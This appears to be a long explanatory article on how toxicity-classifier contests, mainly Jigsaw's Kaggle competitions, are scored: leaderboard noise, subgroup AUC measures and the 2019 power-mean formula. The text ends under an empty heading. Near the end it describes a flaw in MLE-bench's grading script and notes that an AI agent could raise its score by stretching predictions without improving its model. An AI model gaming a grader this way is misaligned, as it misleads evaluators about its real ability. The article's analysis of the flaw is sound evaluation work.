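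*Kaggle Chronicles* reports that public and private scores differ by 5–10% on average and takes this as a sign that models mostly generalise well. The percentage is the average difference between a participant's two scores, divided by the gap between the contest's best and worst public scores. Contests scored by AUC usually include a near-random entry, which scores about 0.50. If public scores ran from 0.50 to 0.99, a 5% difference would be about 0.025, more than ten times the gap between bronze and first place in 2018. Part of that difference may be a shift shared by all entries, which wouldn't affect their order.

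Varoquaux and Cheplygina tested whether the winner's lead was larger than the noise in eight Kaggle contests on medical images. They measured the winner's lead over the entry at the edge of the top 10% and compared it with how widely the gap between public and private scores varied across entries. In five contests, this noise was larger than the lead. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public set to the private one by more than the lead. The winner was clearly ahead in only the remaining two.

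The medical contests had much smaller test sets than Jigsaw's. According to slides by Varoquaux, they had 120 cases for schizophrenia, at most 1,000 for lung cancer and 5,500 for a contest on outlining nerves, which was one of the two with a clear winner. The measure also somewhat overstates the noise in the final ranking, because it combines chance variation from the public and private test sets, and only the private set affects that ranking. The result may not apply to toxicity detection, but it does show that the winning margin in a contest with prize money can be smaller than the noise.

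This is consistent with the studies that found little overfitting. A model that scored 0.9870 on the public leaderboard and 0.9866 on the private one would have generalised very well, but by the 2018 cut-offs it would have dropped from silver to bronze.

The risk of overfitting grows when people keep using the same test set for years. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an abstract-puzzle contest whose organisers acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Kaggle made the 2018 toxicity test labels public after the contest, so anyone can now check a model against them as often as they like.

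### The severity contest of 2021–22

The reshuffle in Jigsaw's fourth Kaggle contest was far larger than these averages. Jigsaw's description, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, explains that people find it hard to decide whether a single comment is toxic, and easier to say which of two is worse. Professional raters compared pairs of Wikipedia comments, and competitors scored about 14,000 comments. A model's result was the share of the raters' several hundred thousand judgements that matched its scores. Unlike in AUC, both comments in a pair could be toxic. Raters also sometimes disagreed about the same pair, so no model could match every judgement.

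Jigsaw supplied pairs for validation but no training data, so teams had to build their own, mostly from the earlier contests, and decide what "more severe" meant. One team, in *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), scored each comment by adding points for the six labels from the 2018 contest: 12 for severe toxic, 9 for identity hate, 8 for threat, 6 for insult, 5 for obscene and 4 for toxic. Another team could reasonably have chosen different weights and trained a different model.

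A competitor who finished 40th of 2,302 reports in *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (2022) that the public leaderboard used only about 5% of the test data. When the private results came out, most of the final top 50 had risen by more than 1,000 places.

During the contest, this competitor tracked a validation score and a public leaderboard score, and improving one tended to lower the other. Neural language models did well on the validation pairs, where the best agreed with the raters about 70% of the time, but badly on the public leaderboard. Simple linear models based on word counts did the opposite. The competitor compromised by giving the validation score three quarters of the weight and the public score one quarter.

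Fitting to the public leaderboard may explain some of the reshuffle, but a small public set and uncertainty about what the test comments were like could cause a large reshuffle even without any tuning. The reshuffle is much stronger evidence against the public ranking than against the final one, which was based on far more data.

On the last day, the competitor added one linear model to three neural ones and entered the blend as a second submission, although it had neither the best validation score nor the best public score. It raised the competitor's private leaderboard score only slightly, but without it the competitor would have finished more than ten places lower.

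## How can overall AUC rise while one group is treated worse?

AUC is an average over every possible pairing of a toxic comment with a harmless one, and comments about a small group appear in few of those pairs. A new model can therefore get much worse at ranking those comments and still move up the leaderboard, even when a paired test shows that its overall gain of 0.001 is real.

### Three AUCs for each identity

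To measure this, Borkan and colleagues sort the test comments by whether they are toxic and whether they mention a given identity. They call toxic comments "positive" and harmless ones "negative". Comments that don't mention the identity are the background. They then calculate three AUCs, each of which uses only one kind of pair:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity. A low value means the model can't tell abuse of the group from ordinary talk about it.
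- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the identity. A low value points to false alarms about the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the identity. A low value points to missed abuse.

The remaining pairs, with no mention of the identity on either side, give a background AUC.

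The six invented comments from earlier had the same overall AUC before and after the swaps that removed every error about Muslims. The separate AUCs tell the two versions apart:

| Measure | Pairs | Original scores | After the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background AUC | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| BPSN AUC | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| BNSP AUC | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subgroup AUC | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall AUC | 9 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

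Borkan and colleagues used simulated scores to show which fault lowers which measure. When they moved all of a group's scores well up, BPSN AUC fell to 0.76 and the other two stayed at 1.0. When they moved the scores down, BNSP AUC fell to 0.77 instead. When they mixed up toxic and harmless comments within the group, Subgroup AUC fell to 0.93 and the other two barely changed. (A small shift that leaves the order intact affects none of the three, so they added two further measures, called average equality gaps, to detect it.)

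### How much each AUC counts

Overall AUC is a weighted average of the four. Let p be the share of toxic comments that mention the identity, and q the share of harmless comments that do. If we draw one toxic and one harmless comment at random, the chance that both mention the identity is pq. The chance that only the harmless one does is (1 − p)q, and so on for the other two cases. Multiplying each chance by the AUC for that kind of pair gives:

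Overall AUC = (1 − p)(1 − q) × background AUC + (1 − p)q × BPSN AUC + p(1 − q) × BNSP AUC + pq × Subgroup AUC

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) splits a related measure in the same way. The formula is exact, and it works for the six comments, where p and q are both 1/3.

Real groups are much smaller than that. Jigsaw's dataset for studying bias has 1,804,875 comments, of which 8% are toxic. Raters marked 10,997 as mentioning homosexuality, and 28.38% of those are toxic. That makes about 3,121 toxic and 7,876 harmless comments:

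p = 3,121 / 144,390 ≈ 0.0216

q = 7,876 / 1,660,485 ≈ 0.0047

BPSN AUC therefore has a weight of 0.9784 × 0.0047, or about 0.0046, in overall AUC. If BPSN AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.70, a harmless comment about homosexuality outranks a toxic background comment in 30% of pairings instead of 10%, but overall AUC falls by only 0.0009.

That figure is probably too low, because raters checked only about a quarter of the comments for identities. The calculation treats all the unchecked ones as if none mentioned homosexuality. The alternative is to use only the checked comments. TensorFlow's *civil comments* page lists 448,000 of them, and a note in code from the Community Data Science Collective, a research group, puts the toxic ones at about 50,000. The weights for homosexuality then look like this:

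| Part of overall AUC | Weight in the whole dataset | Weight in the checked comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background AUC | 0.9737 | 0.9190 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.0215 | 0.0612 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.0046 | 0.0186 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |

With the weights in the last column, the same fall in BPSN AUC lowers overall AUC by 0.0037. This figure may be too high for ordinary comments, because Jigsaw used earlier models to choose some of the comments that raters checked, so that they would often see mentions of identities. The fall therefore probably lowers overall AUC by between 0.0009 and 0.0037.

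In the 2018 contest, the winners' translated paraphrases raised one network's score by 0.0012. If a similar technique raised background AUC by that much here, it would more than offset the 0.0009 loss, and overall AUC would still rise slightly even if the model had become far worse for harmless comments about gay people. It wouldn't offset the 0.0037 loss. That would require background AUC to rise by about 0.0040, which is a large gain near the top of a leaderboard but a small difference between a simple model and a good one.

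A drop in performance on a smaller group is easier to hide because it lowers overall AUC less. In the whole dataset, 53,429 comments mention women and 2,499 mention transgender people. A fall of 0.20 in BPSN AUC for women would lower overall AUC by 0.0053, while the same fall for transgender people would lower it by only 0.0002.

In the worst case, a model could rank all 7,876 harmless comments about homosexuality above every toxic comment about anything else and still have an overall AUC of 0.995, if it made no other mistakes. On the checked comments alone, its AUC could be 0.981.

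### When bias itself raises the score

A model can also raise its overall AUC by scoring every comment about a group higher, with no improvement anywhere else. Harmless comments about the group then outrank more of the toxic background comments, which lowers BPSN AUC. Toxic comments about the group also outrank more of the harmless background comments, which raises BNSP AUC. For homosexuality, BNSP AUC has more than four times the weight of BPSN AUC in the overall AUC, so the overall AUC can rise even though BPSN AUC falls.

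Here is an invented example with the weights from the whole dataset:

| Measure | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Background AUC | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall AUC | 0.96858 | 0.96894 |

The shifted model's overall AUC rises by 0.00036, more than the gap between bronze and silver in 2018. Its Subgroup AUC for comments about gay people is unchanged, so it is no better at separating toxic from non-toxic comments about them.

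BNSP AUC has the greater weight whenever p is larger than q, meaning that comments about the group are toxic more often than other comments. An upward shift is therefore most likely to raise overall AUC when the group attracts a lot of abuse online. But with the weights from the checked comments, the gain and the loss in this example almost cancel out, and overall AUC falls by 0.00004.

The shift also helps gay people somewhat, since moderators would find more of the abuse aimed at them. That benefit and the extra false alarms affect overall AUC only through the number of pairs of toxic and non-toxic comments ranked correctly.

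### Why models learn identity words as a sign of abuse

A model can learn such a shift from its training data without anyone designing it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a model that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the paper's test comments were toxic. If the same share of the training comments was toxic, then so were nearly six in ten of the training comments containing "gay".

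A model that treats the word as a sign of abuse will therefore be right about most of those comments. It would do better still by reading the rest of the sentence, but Dixon and colleagues explain that without enough harmless examples, the model has no error signal to make it take the context into account.

Other identity words were less concentrated in toxic comments. By the same calculation, about 38% of comments with "homosexual" were toxic, 19% with "muslim" and 11% with "black". "Atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall. Toxic comments also tend to be short, and the model was sensitive to length.

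The result was high scores for plainly harmless sentences. *Conversation—AI*, Vasserman's slides about Jigsaw's work, gives three examples from a model trained without any correction. A one-line definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46, and a remark that being transgender has nothing to do with sexual orientation scored 0.52. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was opening that day scored 0.82. At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, the announcement would trigger a warning to its writer.

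According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's Perspective model did well on its test data, and the team had checked the raters' labels for accuracy. Users then found the false alarms that these checks had missed, and a second audit traced them to the mix of toxic and harmless comments with identity terms in the training set. If most of the comments that contain "gay" really are abusive, a model trained on perfectly labelled data will still learn to associate the word with abuse. That association will then raise its score on a test set drawn from the same source.

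Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding harmless text. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, and chose them so that each word was about as often toxic as the dataset as a whole, at each comment length. They didn't pay raters to label all the passages, but they checked 1,000 and found 99.5% harmless. For comparison, they also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages. They trained each version ten times and averaged the results:

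| Model | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on identity sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With targeted passages | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The identity sentences came from templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". On these sentences, the targeted passages also reduced the differences in false positive rate between identity words by 29%. The random passages slightly increased those differences, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

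Dixon and colleagues reasonably conclude that the correction did not meaningfully reduce overall quality. A difference of 0.001 on about 3,000 toxic test comments could easily be chance. But a leaderboard that ranked these models on ordinary comments would have put the original model first, even though it was more biased. In 2018, a drop of that size was enough to move a competitor from a gold medal to a bronze.

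Models newer than these early ones still link identity words with toxicity. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes this as a common fault and notes that it penalises anti-racist comments as well as neutral ones. Large language models have a similar problem with whole topics. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examined scenarios that language models wrote freely to find topics associated with the models' false alarms. Political themes had the strongest association. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model but one of the more advanced in the study, had stronger stereotypes than simpler models. The paper suggests two possible causes, an uneven mix of topics in the training text and safety training that penalises some themes too heavily. It concludes that keyword filters alone won't fix the problem.

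### Perspective's first and sixth models

To improve Perspective, Jigsaw used the same method of adding harmless text. Borkan and colleagues compared the service's first toxicity model with its sixth, which included the correction, on about 77,000 template sentences. Half of the sentences were toxic, and the full set covered 50 identity terms.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model | Subgroup AUC, first model | Subgroup AUC, sixth model |
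|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than chance, meaning that the first model gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher score than a toxic sentence about some other group more often than not. Yet its Subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so among sentences containing the word, it nearly always scored a toxic one above a harmless one. The model scored all of these sentences too high. Someone who measured AUC only on them would have found almost nothing wrong.

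The model rarely missed abuse of these groups, with a BNSP AUC of 1.0 for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian". "Straight" showed a much weaker version of the opposite pattern, with a BPSN AUC of 1.0 and a BNSP AUC of 0.94.

The sixth model was much better but still uneven. With an AUC of 0.84, it scored a harmless sentence containing "gay" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about another group in roughly one pairing in six. The sentences were so simple that any reader would classify them correctly.

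### Why Jigsaw dropped pinned AUC

Jigsaw tried to measure this with a single number before settling on three. Dixon and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with an invented model that scored comments containing "short" much higher than comments containing "tall" or "average". Its AUC was 0.93 within each group, which hid the bias. Its AUC on all comments combined was only 0.79, but this didn't show which group was responsible.

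Their solution, pinned AUC, mixes equal numbers of comments from the group and from the whole dataset, then calculates one AUC on the mixture. In the example, it was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two groups, which correctly showed that "short" was the group treated worse.

But pinned AUC is itself a weighted average of the same kinds of pair, and the weights depend on how many of the group's comments are toxic. Borkan and colleagues showed this by deleting a random half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template set, which left 66% of the "gay" sentences toxic. Over 100 repetitions, the first Perspective model's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on average, although the model was unchanged.

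Under their formula, overall AUC rises because the deletion reduces the share of pairs on which the model did worst, those with a harmless "gay" sentence and a toxic general one. In the balanced set, each kind of pair makes up a quarter of the total. After the deletion, these pairs make up only about 17%.

Even on balanced data, the average can make a severe problem look mild. For the word "homosexual", the first model had a pinned AUC of 0.85 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43.

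Template writers can make half the sentences toxic for every group, but in real comments the toxic share varies by group. In Jigsaw's dataset, 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality are toxic, compared with 14% of those mentioning women. Pinned AUC could therefore differ between the two groups even if a model treated them identically. The three newer AUCs avoid this because each uses only one kind of pair. Deleting harmless comments at random makes BPSN AUC less precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

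### A smaller improvement on real comments

Borkan and colleagues had people mark which identities each comment mentioned, which let them repeat the Perspective comparison on real comments. The annotators also caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity words would miss.

On comments under 100 characters, the sixth model did better than the first for most identities and on most measures. The two models differed much less on comments of all lengths. Vasserman describes the results on real data as mixed, after a clear improvement on the templates.

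Jigsaw's method of correction probably explains much of the difference. It added harmless text mostly at short lengths, where the imbalance was worst and the first model was more biased. This brought the results for short comments closer to the rest, but the improvement may not have carried over to longer comments. The measures also didn't improve for comments mentioning black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text.

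Tests on real comments also revealed a fault that tests on templates had missed. The first model could tell toxic template sentences from harmless ones within every group, but its scores for toxic and harmless short real comments about gay people overlapped almost entirely. Lowering all the scores for such comments would have reduced the false alarms without helping the model recognise which ones were abusive.

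## What changed when the 2019 competition scored subgroup bias?

In 2019 Jigsaw built Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC into the ranking of its second Kaggle contest, Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification. More than 3,000 teams entered, according to Vasserman. They trained their models on 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that had shut down in 2017. Overall AUC now made up a quarter of a team's score. The other three quarters depended on comments about nine groups, so a team that neglected those comments would probably lose places.

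### The 2019 score

Kaggle calculated the three subgroup AUCs for each of nine identities: male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. That gave 27 numbers per entry. It then combined the nine values of each measure into a power mean, a kind of average in which low values count for more:

M = [ (m₁^−5 + m₂^−5 + … + m₉^−5) / 9 ]^(−1/5)

Raising an AUC to the power −5 turns a low value into a large number, so 0.95 becomes 1.29 and 0.85 becomes 2.25. The final power of −1/5 brings the result back to the scale of an AUC. The score is the plain average of four parts:

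Score = ¼ × overall AUC + ¼ × M(Subgroup) + ¼ × M(BPSN) + ¼ × M(BNSP)

Competitors only had to predict toxicity, according to the GitHub notes *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. They could use the identity labels in training, but a finished model received only the text as input.

The size of a group no longer affects its weight in the score. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, counted 64,544 training comments that mention men and 6,218 that mention mental illness, but the scoring formula treats the two groups alike.

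Groups below Kaggle's minimum of 500 test comments, such as transgender people, counted for less. A fall of 0.20 in their BPSN AUC, which lowers overall AUC by about 0.0002, would lower the 2019 score by roughly 0.0001. A model could therefore treat comments about them much worse with an even smaller loss of score than in a contest ranked on overall AUC alone.

### What it costs to fail one group

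Suppose a model has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for all nine identities, which makes the power mean 0.95 too. A new version then raises more false alarms about gay people, and BPSN AUC for that group falls to 0.85:

M(BPSN) = [ (8 × 1.2924 + 2.2537) / 9 ]^(−1/5) ≈ 0.935

The power mean falls by 0.015, which lowers the model's score by about 0.0037. With the weights from Jigsaw's data, the same fall would lower overall AUC by only 0.0005 to 0.0019. So this fault lowers the 2019 score at least twice as much as it would lower overall AUC, and perhaps eight times as much.

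Most of that increase comes from giving each group an equal share. A plain average of the nine values would have fallen to 0.939, lowering the score by 0.0028, so the exponent of −5 adds only about a third. The exponent matters much more when a model fails a group badly. Perspective's first model had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual" on Jigsaw's template sentences. If one of nine values were 0.43 and the rest 0.95, the power mean would be 0.65 and the model's score would fall by 0.075, compared with 0.014 under a plain average.

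A team can make up for a moderate loss elsewhere, though. These three invented models differ only in BPSN AUC:

| Model | BPSN AUC for gay people | BPSN AUC for the other eight groups | Power mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| More false alarms about gay people | 0.850 | 0.950 | 0.935 |
| Same false alarms, other groups better | 0.850 | 0.969 | 0.950 |

The first and last models get the same score. A team could also recover the 0.0037 by raising either overall AUC or one of the other two power means by 0.015.

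The formula gives teams some reason to work on the weakest group. In the middle row, an extra 0.01 of BPSN AUC for gay people raises the score nearly twice as much as an extra 0.01 for any other single group. But a technique that adds 0.01 for all eight other groups raises the score about four times as much as one that adds 0.01 for gay people alone. A bigger language model or a better blend is likely to improve all eight.

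### Two models with similar scores

Two BERT models from a study of the contest data show how much a single score can hide. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained one model on an ordinary mix of comments. They trained the other on the same number of comments, 360,975, but left out those that raters had linked to an identity. They published all 27 subgroup AUCs for each model, from which the 2019 score follows:

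| Measure | Ordinary mix | No identity comments |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| Power mean of Subgroup AUC | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| Power mean of BPSN AUC | 0.899 | 0.941 |
| Power mean of BNSP AUC | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| 2019 score | 0.934 | 0.936 |

The model trained without identity comments scored slightly higher. It raised fewer false alarms about gay people, with a BPSN AUC of 0.944 against 0.87, because it had never learned to link them with abuse. But it missed more abuse of them, with a BNSP AUC of 0.927 against 0.973, and was worse at telling abuse of gay people from ordinary talk about them.

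Bikkanur and Zorian preferred the other model. They gave most weight to Subgroup AUC and concluded that a classifier needs training on comments about identities to classify them well. A site that removes comments automatically might disagree, since false alarms do more damage there. The 2019 score counts the two errors equally, and the gap of 0.002 doesn't show which error a site would get.

(Some of the published AUCs have only two decimal places, so the gap is approximate. The scores also come from the study's own test comments and aren't comparable with the Kaggle leaderboard.)

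### How teams raised the score

Vasserman says the winners used BERT models and "identity-aware data weighting". Training penalizes a model for every wrong score, and weighting multiplies the penalty on chosen comments. If a model gives a harmless comment about gay people a score of 0.6, the log-loss penalty is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92. Triple weight raises the penalty to about 2.75, so that mistake has more influence on how training adjusts the model. Weighting needs no new text, whereas Jigsaw had added Wikipedia passages to train Perspective.

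Reducing the bias required a custom loss or sample weighting, according to *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, yurayli's notes on an entry that finished in the top 5%. The entry also used soft labels, so the model learned the share of raters who had called a comment toxic rather than a yes-or-no label. This distinguished a comment that four of ten raters called toxic from one that none did. The notes also report comparable results from knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate an ensemble and would make an entry much easier for a website to run.

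The third-placed team's code, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (sakami0000), combines BERT, GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) and several older neural networks. The team trained some of the BERT models on the 2018 contest's comments before training them on the 2019 ones. By default, the code for the language models discards half of the non-toxic training comments, which are far more common than toxic ones. A search program chooses each model's weight in the blend by splitting the validation comments ten times and trying 300 sets of weights on each split.

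The teams still used many models and searched carefully for the best blend, as in 2018. But their score now partly reflected how their models handled comments about nine groups, and they had labels they could use to improve this.

### Teaching a model to recognise identities

Competitors could also use the identity labels as extra targets. Vaidya and colleagues tested this on the contest data, though not as an entry. Their network predicts both whether a comment is toxic and which of the nine identities it mentions. Training the network to recognise "gay" as an identity is meant to make it less likely to treat the word as an insult. The toxicity prediction supplied 60% of the training penalty and the identity predictions 40%. The researchers also gave triple weight to harmless comments that mention an identity.

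Only 405,130 of the 1.8 million comments had identity labels, so the study first trained a separate model to guess the rest. The main results, averaged over five splits of the data, were:

| Model | Overall AUC | Power mean of Subgroup AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network | 0.9697 | 0.9325 |
| Network with five types of abuse as extra targets | 0.9693 | 0.9317 |
| Network with identities as extra targets | 0.9709 | 0.9407 |

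The last network raises overall AUC by 0.0012, which would add 0.0003 to the 2019 score. It also raises the power mean by 0.0082, which would add 0.0021. Teams would have had much less reason to try this method in a contest ranked on overall AUC. The extra targets also had to be relevant, since predicting types of abuse such as threats and obscenity didn't help.

The study didn't test the identity targets and the triple weights separately, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also reports no BNSP AUC. Heavier penalties on harmless identity comments could lead a model to score all comments about a group lower, which would cut false alarms but hide more abuse. Some evidence against this comes from simple template sentences about six identities, where the network never scored a harmless sentence above 0.40 or a toxic one below 0.80.

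The reported gains for individual groups are harder to explain. Vaidya and colleagues say Subgroup AUC rose by 3–5% for comments about gay, black, Muslim and Jewish people. If those four groups had improved that much and the other five had stayed the same, the power mean would have risen by more than 0.012. It rose by 0.0082, so either some of the other groups got worse or the figures don't quite match.

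The paper also understates how many people stood to benefit. It argues that a gain of 0.8% matters because about 27,700 comments that mention an identity are harmless. But in its own table, about 164,000 of these comments are harmless and roughly 27,700 are toxic.

### From first place to a single BERT

The scores near the top were again close. CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) preserves part of the final ranking. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* gives private scores for three entries that people submitted after the contest, with the places they would have taken. Here they are with the winning score:

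| Entry | Private score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.94734 | 1st |
| Fourth-placed team | 0.947 | 4th |
| Late entry, blend of four models | 0.94656 | Top 10 |
| Late entry, one large BERT | 0.94388 | About 80th |
| Late entry, one small BERT | 0.94295 | About 130th |
| Team in the standings | 0.942 | 208th |
| Team in the standings | 0.936 | 628th |
| Team in the standings | 0.934 | 1,034th |
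| Team in the standings | 0.911 | 2,111th |

The winner scored only 0.0044 higher than a single small BERT model. If the winner's BPSN AUC for one group had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85, its score would have fallen to about 0.9436, or roughly 100th place. A team that noticed such a fault would therefore have had a strong reason to fix it.

But the same figures mean that nobody can tell from the ranking whether the 100th-place entry was an ordinary model that treated the nine groups fairly evenly or a very strong one that failed one of them. Blending also still improved an entry's rank considerably. The four-model blend scored 0.0027 more than the single large BERT, enough to move from about 80th place into the top ten.

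Giving small groups the same weight as large ones also made the score noisier. For an identity with 500 test comments, 100 of them toxic, a Subgroup AUC of 0.87 would have a standard error of about 0.024 by the Hanley-McNeil formula. That AUC makes up about a thirty-sixth of the score, so it adds an error of roughly 0.0007, nearly the whole gap between the winner and the four-model blend. Much of that error would affect all the entries alike, but overall AUC on 97,320 comments has no component that depends so heavily on so few of them.

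### Missing subgroup results

Kaggle had to calculate 27 subgroup AUCs for every entry, but the leaderboard showed only one number per team. The winner's score was 0.94734, and visitors couldn't tell whether comments about Muslims or about black people had lowered it.

It is unclear whether the winners published the subgroup breakdown. Vasserman's slides describe the winners' methods but give no subgroup results, and neither do the notes by sakami0000 and yurayli. Other teams may have posted some on Kaggle's forum, but doing so didn't affect their rank.

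The missing figures would be easy to produce, because Kaggle released the private test comments with their labels after the contest. *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of bias in language models, used those comments in its tests. A team that had kept its predictions could calculate all 27 AUCs in a few minutes.

Researchers have also adopted the combined score. *MAFIA* (2024), a paper on making language models less biased, describes it as a special metric designed to address unintended bias and reports "meaningful improvements" over a BERT baseline. A better score doesn't by itself show that bias fell, because a quarter of it is overall AUC and the rest can rise while results for one group get worse.

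### Back to plain AUC

Jigsaw dropped the 2019 score for its next contest, in 2020, which asked competitors to detect toxic comments in several languages. Kaggle ranked them on ordinary AUC, according to Saifee's *Kaggle 3rd Place Solution*, which calls the task a "vanilla text classification problem". A team that had learned to weight identity comments in 2019 now gained from doing so only if it raised overall AUC.

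The 2021–22 severity contest changed the measure again, to average agreement with raters who had compared pairs of comments. *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* recommends the English data from the two earlier contests for training, so competitors could still get comments with identity labels, but the ranking gave them no particular reason to use those labels.

The pressure to reduce subgroup bias lasted for only one contest, though there may have been good reasons for the change. The 2019 formula needs identity labels on the test comments, and paying people to add them in several languages would have been expensive. Agreement on pairs also has no direct equivalent of BPSN AUC, because it doesn't divide comments into toxic and harmless.

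### How MLE-bench grades the 2019 contest

The 2019 contest is also one of the 75 that Chan and colleagues chose for MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of AI agents. Only developers who run the full benchmark use it, because it isn't among the 22 simpler contests. The grading script has the right nine identities, the exponent of −5 and the four equal weights. But in a public copy, the script changes every prediction of 0.5 or more to 1 and every lower one to 0 before it calculates the AUCs.

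This discards almost all the information about order. If the model flags both comments in a pair, or neither, they tie and count as half. AUC then reduces to:

AUC = ½ × (share of toxic comments flagged + share of harmless comments not flagged)

That quantity is balanced accuracy, and it depends on the threshold. The model's AUC on the six invented comments from earlier was 0.78. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags two of the three toxic comments and one of the three harmless ones, so the script would give it 0.67. If we halve every score, no comment reaches 0.5, and the script would give it 0.50, the same as random guessing. The true AUC would still be 0.78.

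The effect on a realistic model is large. The best ordinary network in the study by Vaidya and colleagues had an overall AUC of 0.9697. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 53% of toxic comments, and 84% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Since 8% of all comments were toxic, it flagged about 0.9% of the non-toxic ones, and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.76.

An agent could raise that figure without improving its model by stretching its scores so that more comments pass 0.5. If toxic and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.97 can reach a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.91, still far below the medal-winning scores of around 0.94 in 2019. An agent that follows the contest's description has no reason to stretch its scores.

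Balanced accuracy is a reasonable metric because it is closer than AUC to how a site flags comments at a fixed threshold. The problem is that MLE-bench awards medals by comparing balanced accuracy scores with human scores that were calculated from the full ranking of the predictions.

In April 2026, Chan and colleagues were postponing fixes until a second version of the benchmark, to avoid invalidating results that developers had already submitted. Their list of known issues didn't include this issue, so the script probably hasn't changed. The list included the 2018 toxicity contest because there was "very little difference" between its top and median scores.

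Correcting the script wouldn't make the scores fully comparable with Kaggle's, because Chan and colleagues took their test sets from each contest's public training data.

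## Do models with higher scores treat subgroups more evenly?

In results published by several research groups, classifiers with much higher overall scores usually treat comments about minorities better too. But when two classifiers are only a few thousandths of AUC apart, the higher score is a poor predictor of which one raises more false alarms about particular groups. Kaggle's leaderboards can't be used to compare overall and subgroup results because they show only one number per team.

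### Sixteen models trained on the same comments

Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, trained 16 models on data from Jigsaw's 2019 contest, each for three passes over the same 310,000 comments. They then measured each model's AUC, averaged over six labels such as toxicity, insult and threat, and its power means of Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC for toxicity alone.

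Ten of the models are pretrained transformers, which are BERT-type language models already trained on large amounts of text. RoBERTa appears four times because the team tried it with four loss functions, the formulas that penalise wrong scores in training.

| Model | AUC | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, focal loss | 0.9818 | 0.8807 | 0.9010 | 0.9597 |
| BERTweet | 0.9816 | 0.8780 | 0.8945 | 0.9603 |
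| RoBERTa, standard loss | 0.9813 | 0.8800 | 0.8901 | 0.9616 |
| RoBERTa, weighted loss | 0.9809 | 0.8741 | 0.8982 | 0.9575 |
| RoBERTa, weighted focal loss | 0.9809 | 0.8734 | 0.8920 | 0.9597 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9804 | 0.8762 | 0.8740 | 0.9644 |
| XLNet | 0.9800 | 0.8738 | 0.8834 | 0.9597 |
| HateBERT | 0.9791 | 0.8744 | 0.8915 | 0.9589 |
| ALBERT | 0.9790 | 0.8674 | 0.8998 | 0.9513 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.9790 | 0.8689 | 0.8859 | 0.9581 |

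The BPSN values span 0.0270, nearly ten times the AUCs' span of 0.0028. DistilBERT's AUC is 0.0014 higher than ALBERT's, but its BPSN is 0.026 lower. Roughly speaking, DistilBERT rates a harmless comment about one of the groups as more toxic than a toxic background comment in 12.6% of pairings, compared with 10.0% for ALBERT.

Duchêne and colleagues recommend DistilBERT because it combines a good AUC with speed, though they note that RoBERTa with focal loss is less biased. DistilBERT also has the lowest BPSN of the ten models, which a developer who read only the AUC column would have no reason to suspect.

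DistilBERT also has the highest BNSP, and ALBERT has the lowest, which suggests that DistilBERT scores all comments about these groups higher. Both models would get about 0.924 under the 2019 formula.

### Large gaps and small ones

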